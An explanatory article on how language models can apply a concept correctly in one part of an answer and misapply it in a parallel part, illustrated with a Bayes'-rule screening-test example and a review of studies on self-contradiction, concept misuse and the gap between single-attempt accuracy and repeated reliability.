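# When an AI Model Applies a Concept Correctly and Then Misapplies It: What This Implies for Trusting Its Skill

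## What does it mean to get a concept right and then wrong in the same answer?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people use them to draft reports, write software and work through calculations. A long answer often requires the model to apply the same concept several times. Sometimes the model applies it correctly in one place and incorrectly a paragraph later, in a case that looks the same.

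An invented example shows the pattern. The staff of a clinic ask a language model to report on two screening tests, A and B. For each test they want to know how likely a patient is to have the disease after testing positive. Three figures settle the matter. The *prevalence* is the share of patients who have the disease. The *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients who test positive. The *false-positive rate* is the share of healthy patients who test positive anyway. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, combines them:

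chance of disease after a positive result = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

The numerator is the share of all patients who are sick and test positive, and the denominator is the share who test positive, whether sick or not. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, apply the formula to test A's figures and get about 9%. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, recommends that doctors use the easier method of imagining 1,000 patients and counting them.

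| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 9% | 5% |
| Sick patients per 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Sick patients who test positive | 9 | 19 |
| Healthy patients per 1,000 | 990 | 980 |
| Healthy patients who test positive | about 89 | 49 |
| Correct chance of disease after a positive result | 9 ÷ 98 = 9.2% | 19 ÷ 68 = 27.9% |
| Chance in the model's report | 9.2% | 95% |

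For test A, the model sets out the count and gets 9.2%. For test B, it writes that a positive result means a 95% chance of disease. A doctor who relied on that answer would treat a positive result as nearly conclusive, even though 49 of every 68 patients who test positive are healthy.

The 95% is probably the sensitivity, copied into the wrong place. The chance that a sick patient tests positive is a different quantity from the chance that a positive patient is sick, and people confuse the two all the time. When Gigerenzer put the problem to 160 gynaecologists, with the figures of test A, 60% of them answered 80% to 90%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, offered medical students the sensitivity as a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, because earlier research had found it among the most common wrong answers.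 (In test B, 95% is also the share of healthy patients who test negative. The model may have taken the number from there, and the report gives no way to tell.)

### The basic terms

A *concept* is a reusable rule, category or principle that determines what counts as a correct case in many contexts. This definition follows *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which includes Bayes' rule among its examples and excludes one-off facts, names and broad topics. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) similarly counts the haiku as a concept, because its rules can be used to classify any poem, but not the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, which is a single fact.

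The passages on tests A and B are *parallel parts*, which are passages, steps or code blocks in one output that call for the same concept in the same way. Using a concept correctly in one part of an output and incorrectly in another is a *local inconsistency*. This need not involve a *self-contradiction*, which is a pair of statements by the same model that cannot both be true. The clinic's report contains no self-contradiction, because a positive result could mean a 9.2% chance of disease on one test and a 95% chance on another. To find the error, a reader has to see that both numbers should have come from the same calculation.

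*Handling Pupils' Misconceptions* (Olivier, 1989) sorts pupils' errors in mathematics by whether they recur. Slips are sporadic errors that both experts and novices make, and usually correct unprompted. A misconception is an underlying belief that leads a pupil to make the same error whenever the same circumstances return. In an example from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will write haikus that all fail in the same way. A doctor who mistakes a test's sensitivity for the answer has this kind of misconception, and would have written 90% for test A and 95% for test B. The model did not write 90% for test A, so its error looks more like a slip.

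It is natural to call the error on test B a slip, but two answers are weak evidence for that. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classifies errors by intention. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip. A physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, because the action went as planned but the plan was bad. Reason also counts failing to apply a good rule as a mistake, so the error on test B might not be a slip under his scheme. The scheme is hard to apply to a model because its output doesn't show what it intended, if it intended anything. It is safer to define the terms by the pattern of errors. A *slip* is a failure to carry out something the agent can do, and it varies from one occasion to the next. A *misconception* is a stable wrong version of a concept, which produces the same error each time the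 agent uses it. To find out which one produced the 95%, the clinic's staff would have to ask the model about forty more tests with new figures and see whether it gave the sensitivity nearly every time or only occasionally.

The 9.2% also deserves a little suspicion, because a correct answer need not come from using the concept correctly. Olivier describes pupils who believe that the longer of two decimals is the larger, and so judge 0.532 larger than 0.62. They get every comparison right when the decimals have the same length, and neither they nor their teachers notice the misconception. Test A uses figures from a stock exercise, and Gigerenzer, Feufel and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all use the same 1%, 90% and 9%. The worked answer may well have been in a model's training data, and the model could reproduce it without having a method that carries over to test B. Success with unfamiliar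 figures would be better evidence that it can apply the concept.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of the name DeepSeek, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell illustrates this with a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he… The words "deserved" and "expected" should get a high probability, and "grapes" a very low one. These probabilities come from training, in which a separate program goes through vast amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable.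 The software around the model then picks one token, usually by *sampling*, or drawing at random with likelier tokens drawn more often. It adds the token to the text, and the model starts over with the longer text.

So when the model reaches the crucial number for test B, its input already includes the correct working for test A, a few lines up. The number it writes then becomes input for everything after it, and a recommendation at the end of the report may build on the 95%. Many current models first write out intermediate reasoning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a chain of thought, and they produce this token by token too.

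A slip can come from an unlucky draw, but a model can also give a wrong token a very high probability, and then it will go wrong on nearly every draw.

### What local inconsistency is not

A model that was simply ignorant of Bayes' rule would fail both tests, or pass one by luck. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may have the capacity a test measures but fail because she misunderstood the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and concludes that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a model has a capacity. A local inconsistency contains one success and one failure.

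We therefore need a separate word, *reliability*, for how regularly a model gets a kind of task right, as distinct from whether it can get it right at all. Two measures separate these: *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Suppose a model applies Bayes' rule correctly nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent. Its pass@4 is 99.99%, but its pass^4 is 0.9 to the fourth power, about 66%. If a report needs the rule in four places, the 66% is the chance that the model gets all four right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind in current models on elementary questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get four related variants all right.

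A *hallucination*, or invented fact, is a different kind of failure. If the model had made up a clinical trial or a sensitivity figure for test B, the staff would have needed an outside source to find out. In the example, all three inputs for test B are correct, but the model misused them, and anyone can find that error by redoing the calculation by hand.

Local inconsistency is also different from getting different answers on different runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems produce inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs, which is unsurprising given sampling. The staff might ask for the report twice and read 95% the first time and 27.9% the second. They would see this variation only by asking again, whereas a local inconsistency appears within a single document. A local inconsistency can also occur without any variation between runs. If the software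 always picked the most probable token, the model should in principle write the same report every time, and that report could still contain the wrong line.

Finally, there may be a good reason to treat two cases differently. Suppose test B were for patients whom a specialist had referred with strong symptoms, half of whom have the disease. Of 1,000 such patients, 500 are sick and 475 of them test positive; 500 are healthy and 25 of them test positive. The chance of disease after a positive result is then 475 in 500, or 95%. The model's sentence would be right, and changing it to match test A would introduce an error. Parallel parts must therefore be alike in the respects that matter to the concept, but their correct answers can still differ, as those for tests A and B do by a factor of three.

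### Jagged ability

AI researchers call a system's abilities *jagged* when it does well on hard tasks and fails at some easy ones. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines jagged competence more formally as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the term to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Mitchell points out that a person's skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. That inference is much less safe with language models.

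*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes an unusually clear case. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new scrambled boards. But it also failed to solve a board one move from completion, and it failed on a finished board, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%, and Bhatia's setup always took the most probable token, so random sampling didn't cause the failures. The model failed on these boards because its training data contained almost no easy ones. A random board has only about a one in three million chance of being within 20 moves of the solution.

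Gans asks what such unevenness means for a user who knows a model's average quality but cannot see where its weak spots are. A bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres illustrates the problem. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long, sagging spans, so the average span underfoot, weighted by distance walked, is 6.8 metres. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. The bridge does not measure any real model, but it shows how a model can improve a great deal on average and still keep surprising its users.

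Local inconsistency is unevenness within a single skill. Jaggedness is mostly about which tasks a model does well, so a user can hope to learn which ones to avoid. Bhatia's readers, for example, know not to give that model nearly finished boards. In the clinic's report, tests A and B are a few lines apart and need the same formula at the same level of difficulty, and nothing in the wording of the task suggests that the model is more likely to get test B wrong. Gans extends jaggedness to neighbouring prompts, which brings it close to local inconsistency. But someone who sends two separate prompts may never compare the answers, whereas the clinic's staff have the success and the failure on the same page.

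That leaves them with two questions. The first is whether the correct passage on test A gives them reason to trust the rest of the report, including the parts nobody has checked. The second is whether they can check the parts against each other. This would be a *consistency check*, which tests whether several outputs fit a relation that correct outputs must satisfy and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It works on this report because 95% does not fit the method that gave 9.2%. But models can also make *correlated errors*, errors that tend to occur together, so agreement between two results is weaker evidence that both are right. If the model had written 90% for test A and 95% for test B, someone comparing the two might not have noticed a problem.

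## How often do models contradict themselves within one output?

Nobody seems to have counted how often a model gets a concept right in one part of an output and wrong in another. Researchers have counted contradictions and searched long solutions for the first error. Their results give some idea of how uneven a single output can be, but they leave out most errors like the one in the clinic's report, where no two sentences contradict each other.

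### Contradictions on request

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, found self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote. This figure isn't the share of sentences that contradict others in the same answer, so it doesn't imply that a ten-sentence answer would contain one or two of them.

The researchers asked four models of the time to describe 30 subjects from Wikipedia, among them Homer Simpson and an Austrian ice hockey season, and collected three descriptions of each subject from each model. A small program then picked out the facts in each sentence and split each fact into three parts, such as "he", "was born" and "August 15, 1955", from a sentence about the computer scientist William T. Freeman. For each fact, the researchers showed the model the text before that sentence, gave it the first two parts, and asked it to write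 the next sentence, filling in the third. This time ChatGPT wrote that Freeman was born in 1960.

To detect conflicts automatically, the researchers had a language model compare the two sentences, explain whether they contradicted each other, and then answer yes or no. For the published rates, three of the researchers labelled the pairs by hand, with two people on each pair. They counted a sentence if any of its facts produced a contradiction. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 15.7%, and the small open model Vicuna-13B had the highest, at 22.9%.

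ChatGPT's description of Freeman therefore contained only the first date. ChatGPT wrote the second because the researchers asked for it, and they point out that a model in typical use writes each sentence once. The 17.7% measures how stable a model's facts are when someone asks for them twice. Random sampling explains little of that figure. When the software picked the most probable token for both sentences, the detector still flagged 17.4% of them, so changing the prompt was enough to change the fact.

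The rate depended heavily on the wording of the second request. When Mündler and colleagues asked ChatGPT only to continue from the same point, with no blank to fill in, the rate fell to 5.1%, because the new sentence was often about something else. When they asked it to rephrase the original sentence, the rate fell to 0.2%. None of these figures measures how often finished text contradicts itself, and they left contradictions between different places in a text to future work.

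Looking for contradictions is useful because it can reveal errors that a reader can't find by looking up the facts. For 35.2% of the contradictions elicited from ChatGPT, neither Wikipedia nor a web search could settle the matter, but a reader would still know that at least one of the two statements was wrong. Both may be wrong, as they were about Freeman, who was born in 1957. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, neither sentence was correct.

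### Contradictions in finished text

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, looked for contradictions within one text. They gave 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words to 21 systems, mostly models from 2025. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, searched each story for conflicting passages and had to quote both. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in his file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

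GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 0.305 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's stories averaged about 9,000 words, so at most one in eleven contained a contradiction that the checker found. Longer stories had more errors, roughly in proportion to their length. The true rates could be nearly twice as high, because the checker found only 55% of the errors that the researchers had planted in a separate set of stories.

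Even doubled, these rates are far below 17.7%. GPT-4o, probably the model in this test most closely related to the 2023 models, had 0.711 contradictions per 10,000 words. At 18 words per sentence, that is one contradiction in nearly 800 sentences. Mündler and colleagues could get GPT-4 to contradict itself on about one sentence in six. The models and the kinds of writing differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the second request.

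Most of the contradictions in the stories concern facts and dates. The closest to a misapplied concept is a breach of the story's own rules, such as a character casting a spell at noon when magic works only at night. Li and colleagues count these breaches together with errors of geography and social custom, and the combined rate was 0.003 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5 and 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A checker can catch a breach of this kind because the story states the rule, whereas the clinic's report may not state Bayes' rule at all.

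For shorter answers there are figures from newer models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested 25 model configurations on 2,415 questions about images. By their definition, an answer has a *logical contradiction* if it keeps two incompatible claims about the same object, value or conclusion, under the same conditions, and does not resolve the conflict. In one of their examples, an answer lists the people in a picture from left to right, puts the white-haired person with glasses fourth, and concludes that this person is fifth. Each model answered every question twice, once after extended reasoning and once without it, and the researchers judged only the final answer. These are the shares of answers with a contradiction for six of the models:

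| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.54% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37% | 1.09% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.83% | 1.08% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |

The mean rate of self-contradiction across all 25 models and both settings was 2.74%. Without the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B, the mean is about 1.6%. Extended reasoning usually lowered the rate, but the rate rose for Kimi K2.5.

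These rates also don't describe everyday use, because Wang and colleagues inflated them by choosing questions that tend to provoke bad answers. If a model's deliberations spill into its final answer and contain a contradiction, the answer counts only as a spill, which lowers the rates. The labels are also unreliable. The language model Seed-2.0-Pro assigned them, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones on 2,500 other answers. Its F1 score for contradictions, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 62.5%, and only a little over half of its flags were right. GPT-5.5's 0.14% is about three answers, so all of them could be false alarms.

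More accurate models tend to contradict themselves less, but training for accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer contradictions. When Wang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models by rewarding only correct answers, accuracy rose by one or two percentage points. The share of answers with a contradiction went from 13.0% to 13.8% in one model and from 9.7% to 9.9% in the other. Given the quality of the labels, these increases are best read as no change.

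### Errors inside the reasoning

An answer can be free of contradictions and still not follow from the reasoning before it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) sorts such mismatches into six kinds. In four of them, the reasoning is missing, too sparse to have produced the answer, incoherent, or self-contradictory. In the other two, the reasoning may be sound enough, but the answer reverses its conclusion or ignores one of its considerations.

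Santano applied this scheme to transcripts of Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b taking safety tests. The tests consisted of 100 open-ended moral questions, 300 multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, and one workplace scenario. Between 0% and 26% of transcripts had a mismatch, depending on the model and the test. The 0% comes from the workplace scenario, which had one transcript per model.

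Most of the 26% comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. The fault in those answers was usually thin reasoning rather than contradiction, and because Gemini provided only a summary of its reasoning, it may be that only the summary was thin. Some answers did contradict the reasoning that preceded them. In one, Gemini's summary ended by concluding that a piece of code pointed to an evaluation, but the model then chose "pretraining" as its answer.

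Claude Opus 4.6 did the labelling. Santano first tested it on 60 transcripts with known labels, having altered many of the transcripts to introduce a mismatch. It caught none of the five in which the reasoning contradicted itself, so this kind of mismatch may be more common than the results suggest. Of the six kinds, it is the closest to local inconsistency.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual steps in 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions, many of which leading models still failed. Each model had to number its steps. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models labelled all 237 after debating them over several rounds. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which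 side had proposed which label.

Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer despite a false step, so about one in six correct answers came with an error in the working. Most of these errors were harmless. Eight were in a line of thought the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that happened not to change the result. The other two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument. In one of those, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls, and its answer was right by luck because the frequency falls too.

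One of the repaired errors is a real case of local inconsistency, with the incorrect use first. The question was about the Choi rank of a quantum channel, which is a mathematical description of how a quantum system changes. The Choi rank is the rank of a matrix that represents the channel. The model first gave the Choi rank of one type of channel as one. Several steps later, it computed the matrix for that type, got the identity matrix of size *d*, and correctly gave the rank as *d*. This is also a self-contradiction, because both answers are about the same channel.

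Another solution contains a consistent error rather than a contradiction. The model had to evaluate two sums of the same type, and it put the same wrong factor into both. The factor was either 1 or −1, so it cancelled when the model combined the sums, and the final answer was right.

The 107 solutions that contain an error may include many more local inconsistencies, but the labels do not identify them. Annotators recorded the first false step, but not which concept it misused or whether another step had used that concept correctly. When the physicists and the language models each named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. In a pilot, annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but 92% of the ratings were identical, and the researchers dropped the question.

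### What the counts leave out

Contradictions and local inconsistencies overlap only partly. The two birth dates for Freeman contradict each other, but they are single facts and involve no misapplied concept. The two Choi ranks are a contradiction and also a local inconsistency. The clinic's report contains a local inconsistency but no contradiction, because its two figures describe different tests.

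Wang and colleagues told their judge to count a contradiction only when both claims concern the same object or quantity, and not to count a calculation error by itself. Either rule would exclude the clinic's error. If the 95% counted as a contradiction because the figures for test B imply 27.9%, then every wrong calculation from stated figures would count too, and anyone counting contradictions would have to redo all the calculations. Under the ordinary definition, a model could have a contradiction rate near zero and still misapply concepts often.

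*TVIR* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, has the same gap. It uses a language model as a judge to count the contradictions in each report. The judge is told to ignore whether the report's statements are true, and to ignore inconsistent terminology unless it leads to a direct contradiction. A judge that followed these instructions would count zero contradictions in the clinic's report.

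Studies of mathematical proofs record reasoning errors, but not in a way that shows whether a model handled similar cases inconsistently. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts mark the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. They need not mark later errors, because the proof has already failed. If a proof had to treat three similar cases and the model got the second one wrong, the labels would show where the proof failed, but not that the model had used the same method correctly in the first case, and nobody would have to check the third. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) counts errors by type and gives the average position of the first one. It notes that a single proof may contain several errors, but these counts cannot show whether the same inference succeeded elsewhere in the proof.

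*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) comes a little closer, because one of its error types is a wrong division into cases, where the cases overlap or leave something out. But this concerns the choice of cases, not how the model handles each one. The scoring also records only whether each type of error appears in a proof, so a proof with an error in one of its three cases would get the same mark as a proof with that error in all three.

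For code, the nearest evidence comes from *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), which examined programs by three Claude models. Of the sixteen programs whose prompts did not mention security, three had real vulnerabilities. These included a debugging tool that outsiders could use to run their own code and two endpoints (addresses where a program answers requests) that exposed other users' files and personal data. The researchers' first checklist had missed all of these.

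When the researchers added one sentence naming the security standard, every insecure construction they had found disappeared. That suggests the models could write the secure version but did not do so by default. The figure of three in sixteen counts programs with an exposed endpoint, and doesn't show whether any other endpoints in those programs checked who was making the request. A program in which some did would be a clear example of local inconsistency.

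To count local inconsistencies directly, annotators would have to mark every place where an output calls for a given concept, judge each use, and keep going after the first error. They could then report the share of outputs with both a correct and an incorrect use. That share could be large even for a fairly reliable model. For example, if each use were independent, a model that applies Bayes' rule correctly nine times in ten would make both correct and incorrect uses in 34% of reports that need the rule four times. Uses within one output probably influence each other, so the true share could be much lower. Tests that put parallel cases in separate prompts avoid most of this labelling, because researchers know in advance which concept each prompt calls for.

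## How often does correct use of a concept fail in a closely related case?

When researchers put related cases in separate prompts, they know beforehand which concept each prompt calls for and can count how often a model handles one case correctly but fails on another. Reported rates range from a few per cent to well over half. Much of this variation comes from the age of the models and the choice of questions, and some comes from how researchers calculate the rates.

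### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, among them slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time, or in 211 of 224 cases. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, using three kinds of task:

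- **Classification:** say whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- **Generation:** produce an instance that meets certain conditions, such as a game with a set number of players in which one of them has a strictly dominant strategy.
- **Editing:** change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The researchers call a failure that follows a correct definition a *potemkin*, after the sham villages of that name. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then wrote words that didn't rhyme where the scheme required them to. When the researchers asked, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme.

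The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but these numbers are not on the same scale. A classification question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore doubled the error rate for classification, so that 1 means no better than chance. A rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong, which is the expected result for a model that knew the answer to 45% of the questions and guessed on the rest. The rates for generation and editing are simply the share of wrong answers, since guessing is very unlikely to produce, for example, a valid sonnet.

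| Model | Classification, as reported | Classification, share wrong | Generation, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
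| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

So the models gave the fewest wrong answers on classification, even though the reported figures make it look like their weakest skill. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was the best at classification and tied for the worst at editing.

Going from a definition to a use is a bigger step than going from test A to test B in the clinic's report, since a person can recite Bayes' rule without being able to work with it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection. In a simulation, they counted a model as having passed only if it had defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly, then measured how it did on ten more. This is closer to the clinic's situation, because the model has already used the concept correctly a few times. The stricter requirement improved the results only modestly.

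Some of the failures may have happened because the tasks were hard. The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts would have succeeded, and they give examples of errors such people would not make. This is weaker evidence than a human score on the same questions. Some labels also depend on judgement. Behavioural scientists decided whether posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" showed a given psychological bias, and experts can disagree about that.

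A wrong use after a correct definition might be a slip, or it might come from a misconception that the definition didn't reveal. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had models judge their own work. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and in a separate query judged whether the text was an instance of that concept. A model with a stable misconception would agree with itself. Across nine models, the judgement contradicted the original intention in about 11% of cases, ranging from 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The researchers doubled the average here too and report it as 0.22.

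Models that agreed with themselves were not always the ones that used concepts correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with itself in fewer than 5% of cases but got 41% of the generation tasks wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate on those tasks and disagreed with itself in about 30% of cases. The generation tasks came with extra conditions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Gemini's errors look more like misconceptions than Claude's do. (Mancoridis and Hitzig have since studied the agreement between generating and judging in its own right.)

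Another test started from a correct answer to an exam question instead of a definition. The model then wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. For example, Claude correctly identified two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. This is correct because they share great-great-grandparents, but Claude rejected the answer when grading it. The researchers count this as a failure because a judge that understood the concept would have accepted the answer. They also had the models write slightly wrong answers, to check whether the judge simply approved everything. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, reported as 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because a judge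 can also accept a wrong answer without anyone noticing the error.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current ones would probably do better, at least on concepts as familiar as these.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

The best evidence on current models comes from much easier questions. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary prompts on which Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

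The exam uses both of the measures that separate ability from reliability. If a model gets a question right with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k

With more attempts, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero. For a model that is right 97% of the time:

| Attempts | At least one right (pass@k) | All right (pass^k) |
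|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| 16 | practically 100% | 61.4% |

The row for 16 attempts matters because a family requires 16 correct answers. According to Faisal, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, a measure Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4. Each model actually answered every prompt six times, which gives fifteen possible sets of four answers per prompt. The usual estimate of pass^4 is the share of those sets with no errors. If one of the six answers is wrong, five of the fifteen sets have no errors, so the estimated pass^4 for that prompt is one third.

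The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Faisal reports 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was outside the top five, and 18.6% for the weakest model in the test. On family pass@4, a more lenient measure that credits a family if the model can solve it within four attempts, the top five all scored 100%, and even the weakest model could solve nearly every family.

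GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a small share of families. It got 97.8% of single attempts right and had a clean record on 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have had a clean record on only about 70%. If it had failed some families completely and never erred on the rest, the figure would have been 97.8%, which is much closer to the actual result. Roughly ten families account for most of the errors, and the model was wrong about three times in ten within them. It could solve all of these families, so its failures there varied between attempts, between variants or both. They are slips by the definitions used here, but they occur mainly on certain kinds of question.

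Extrapolating from such scores requires knowing whether errors cluster. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if the small error rate compounds at each step. At 97% accuracy per step and with independent errors, most tasks of 23 or more steps fail. When errors cluster, many tasks have no errors and a minority go wrong repeatedly. A user whose task falls in a bad cluster faces a much higher error rate than the average suggests, and one success there is weak evidence about the next attempt.

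None of these rates describes ordinary use, and they would be lower on elementary questions that had not been selected for failure. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if the failure had "shock value", meaning that it would look absurd in a model of such ability. Comparisons between companies also need some care. Four of the five screening models came from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the set may be tilted towards questions that Google's and Anthropic's models tend to get wrong.

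Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. This is below the best models' score, so people would also make mistakes in some families.

The exam also tests visual perception more than concepts. Errors of visual perception make up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas's breakdown attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and another 23% to miscounted objects. A model that misreads a neon sign may still understand the instruction. The families closest to the clinic's problem are text-only, such as the eight in which the model must manipulate symbols strictly by rule and the thirteen in which it must obey restrictions on its output. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones. The 85.8%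 figure therefore probably makes the best models look worse than they would be on a written report that needs Bayes' rule four times.

### The same question in other words

Researchers were rewording test questions long before this exam, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of that work. A 2021 study found that language models often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased factual questions. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, showed that small symbolic changes to a maths problem, or an added clause irrelevant to its logic, could shift models' performance considerably. In another study, changing only a prompt's formatting moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

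Humanity's First Exam combines repeated attempts with variations, so its headline score doesn't show which of the two causes a failure. Faghih and colleagues had 13 models answer questions in several wordings with random sampling turned off, so any change in the answer had to come from the wording. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of a set of school-level maths problems right in their original form and 89.7% on average across all the wordings, but its results conflicted from one wording to another on 15% of the problems. The average shows little of this because a new wording sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

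The smallest model in the study, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters, gave conflicting results on 48% of problems, compared with 16% for the version with 32 billion parameters. Letting the Qwen models reason at length before answering also made them more consistent on average, though they still changed some answers when the wording changed.

Part of the instability may come from the paraphrases, which GPT-4.1-mini wrote. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. With several paraphrases for each problem, a few faulty ones could create conflicts on a fair number of problems. Almost every model, strong or weak, also lost between three and six points on the reworded school problems, which is a little suspicious. Flawed paraphrases could explain the drop, but so could models having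 seen the original wording in training, which would raise their scores on the originals. Faghih and colleagues repeated the validation with stricter checks and report that their conclusions didn't change.

### Orderings, family trees and bets

The tests so far compare each answer with a known correct one. Another kind of test checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models compare every pair of items in a list, such as which of two events came first or which of two American cities is further east. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, at least one answer must be wrong, but you can't tell that by looking at any one pair alone.

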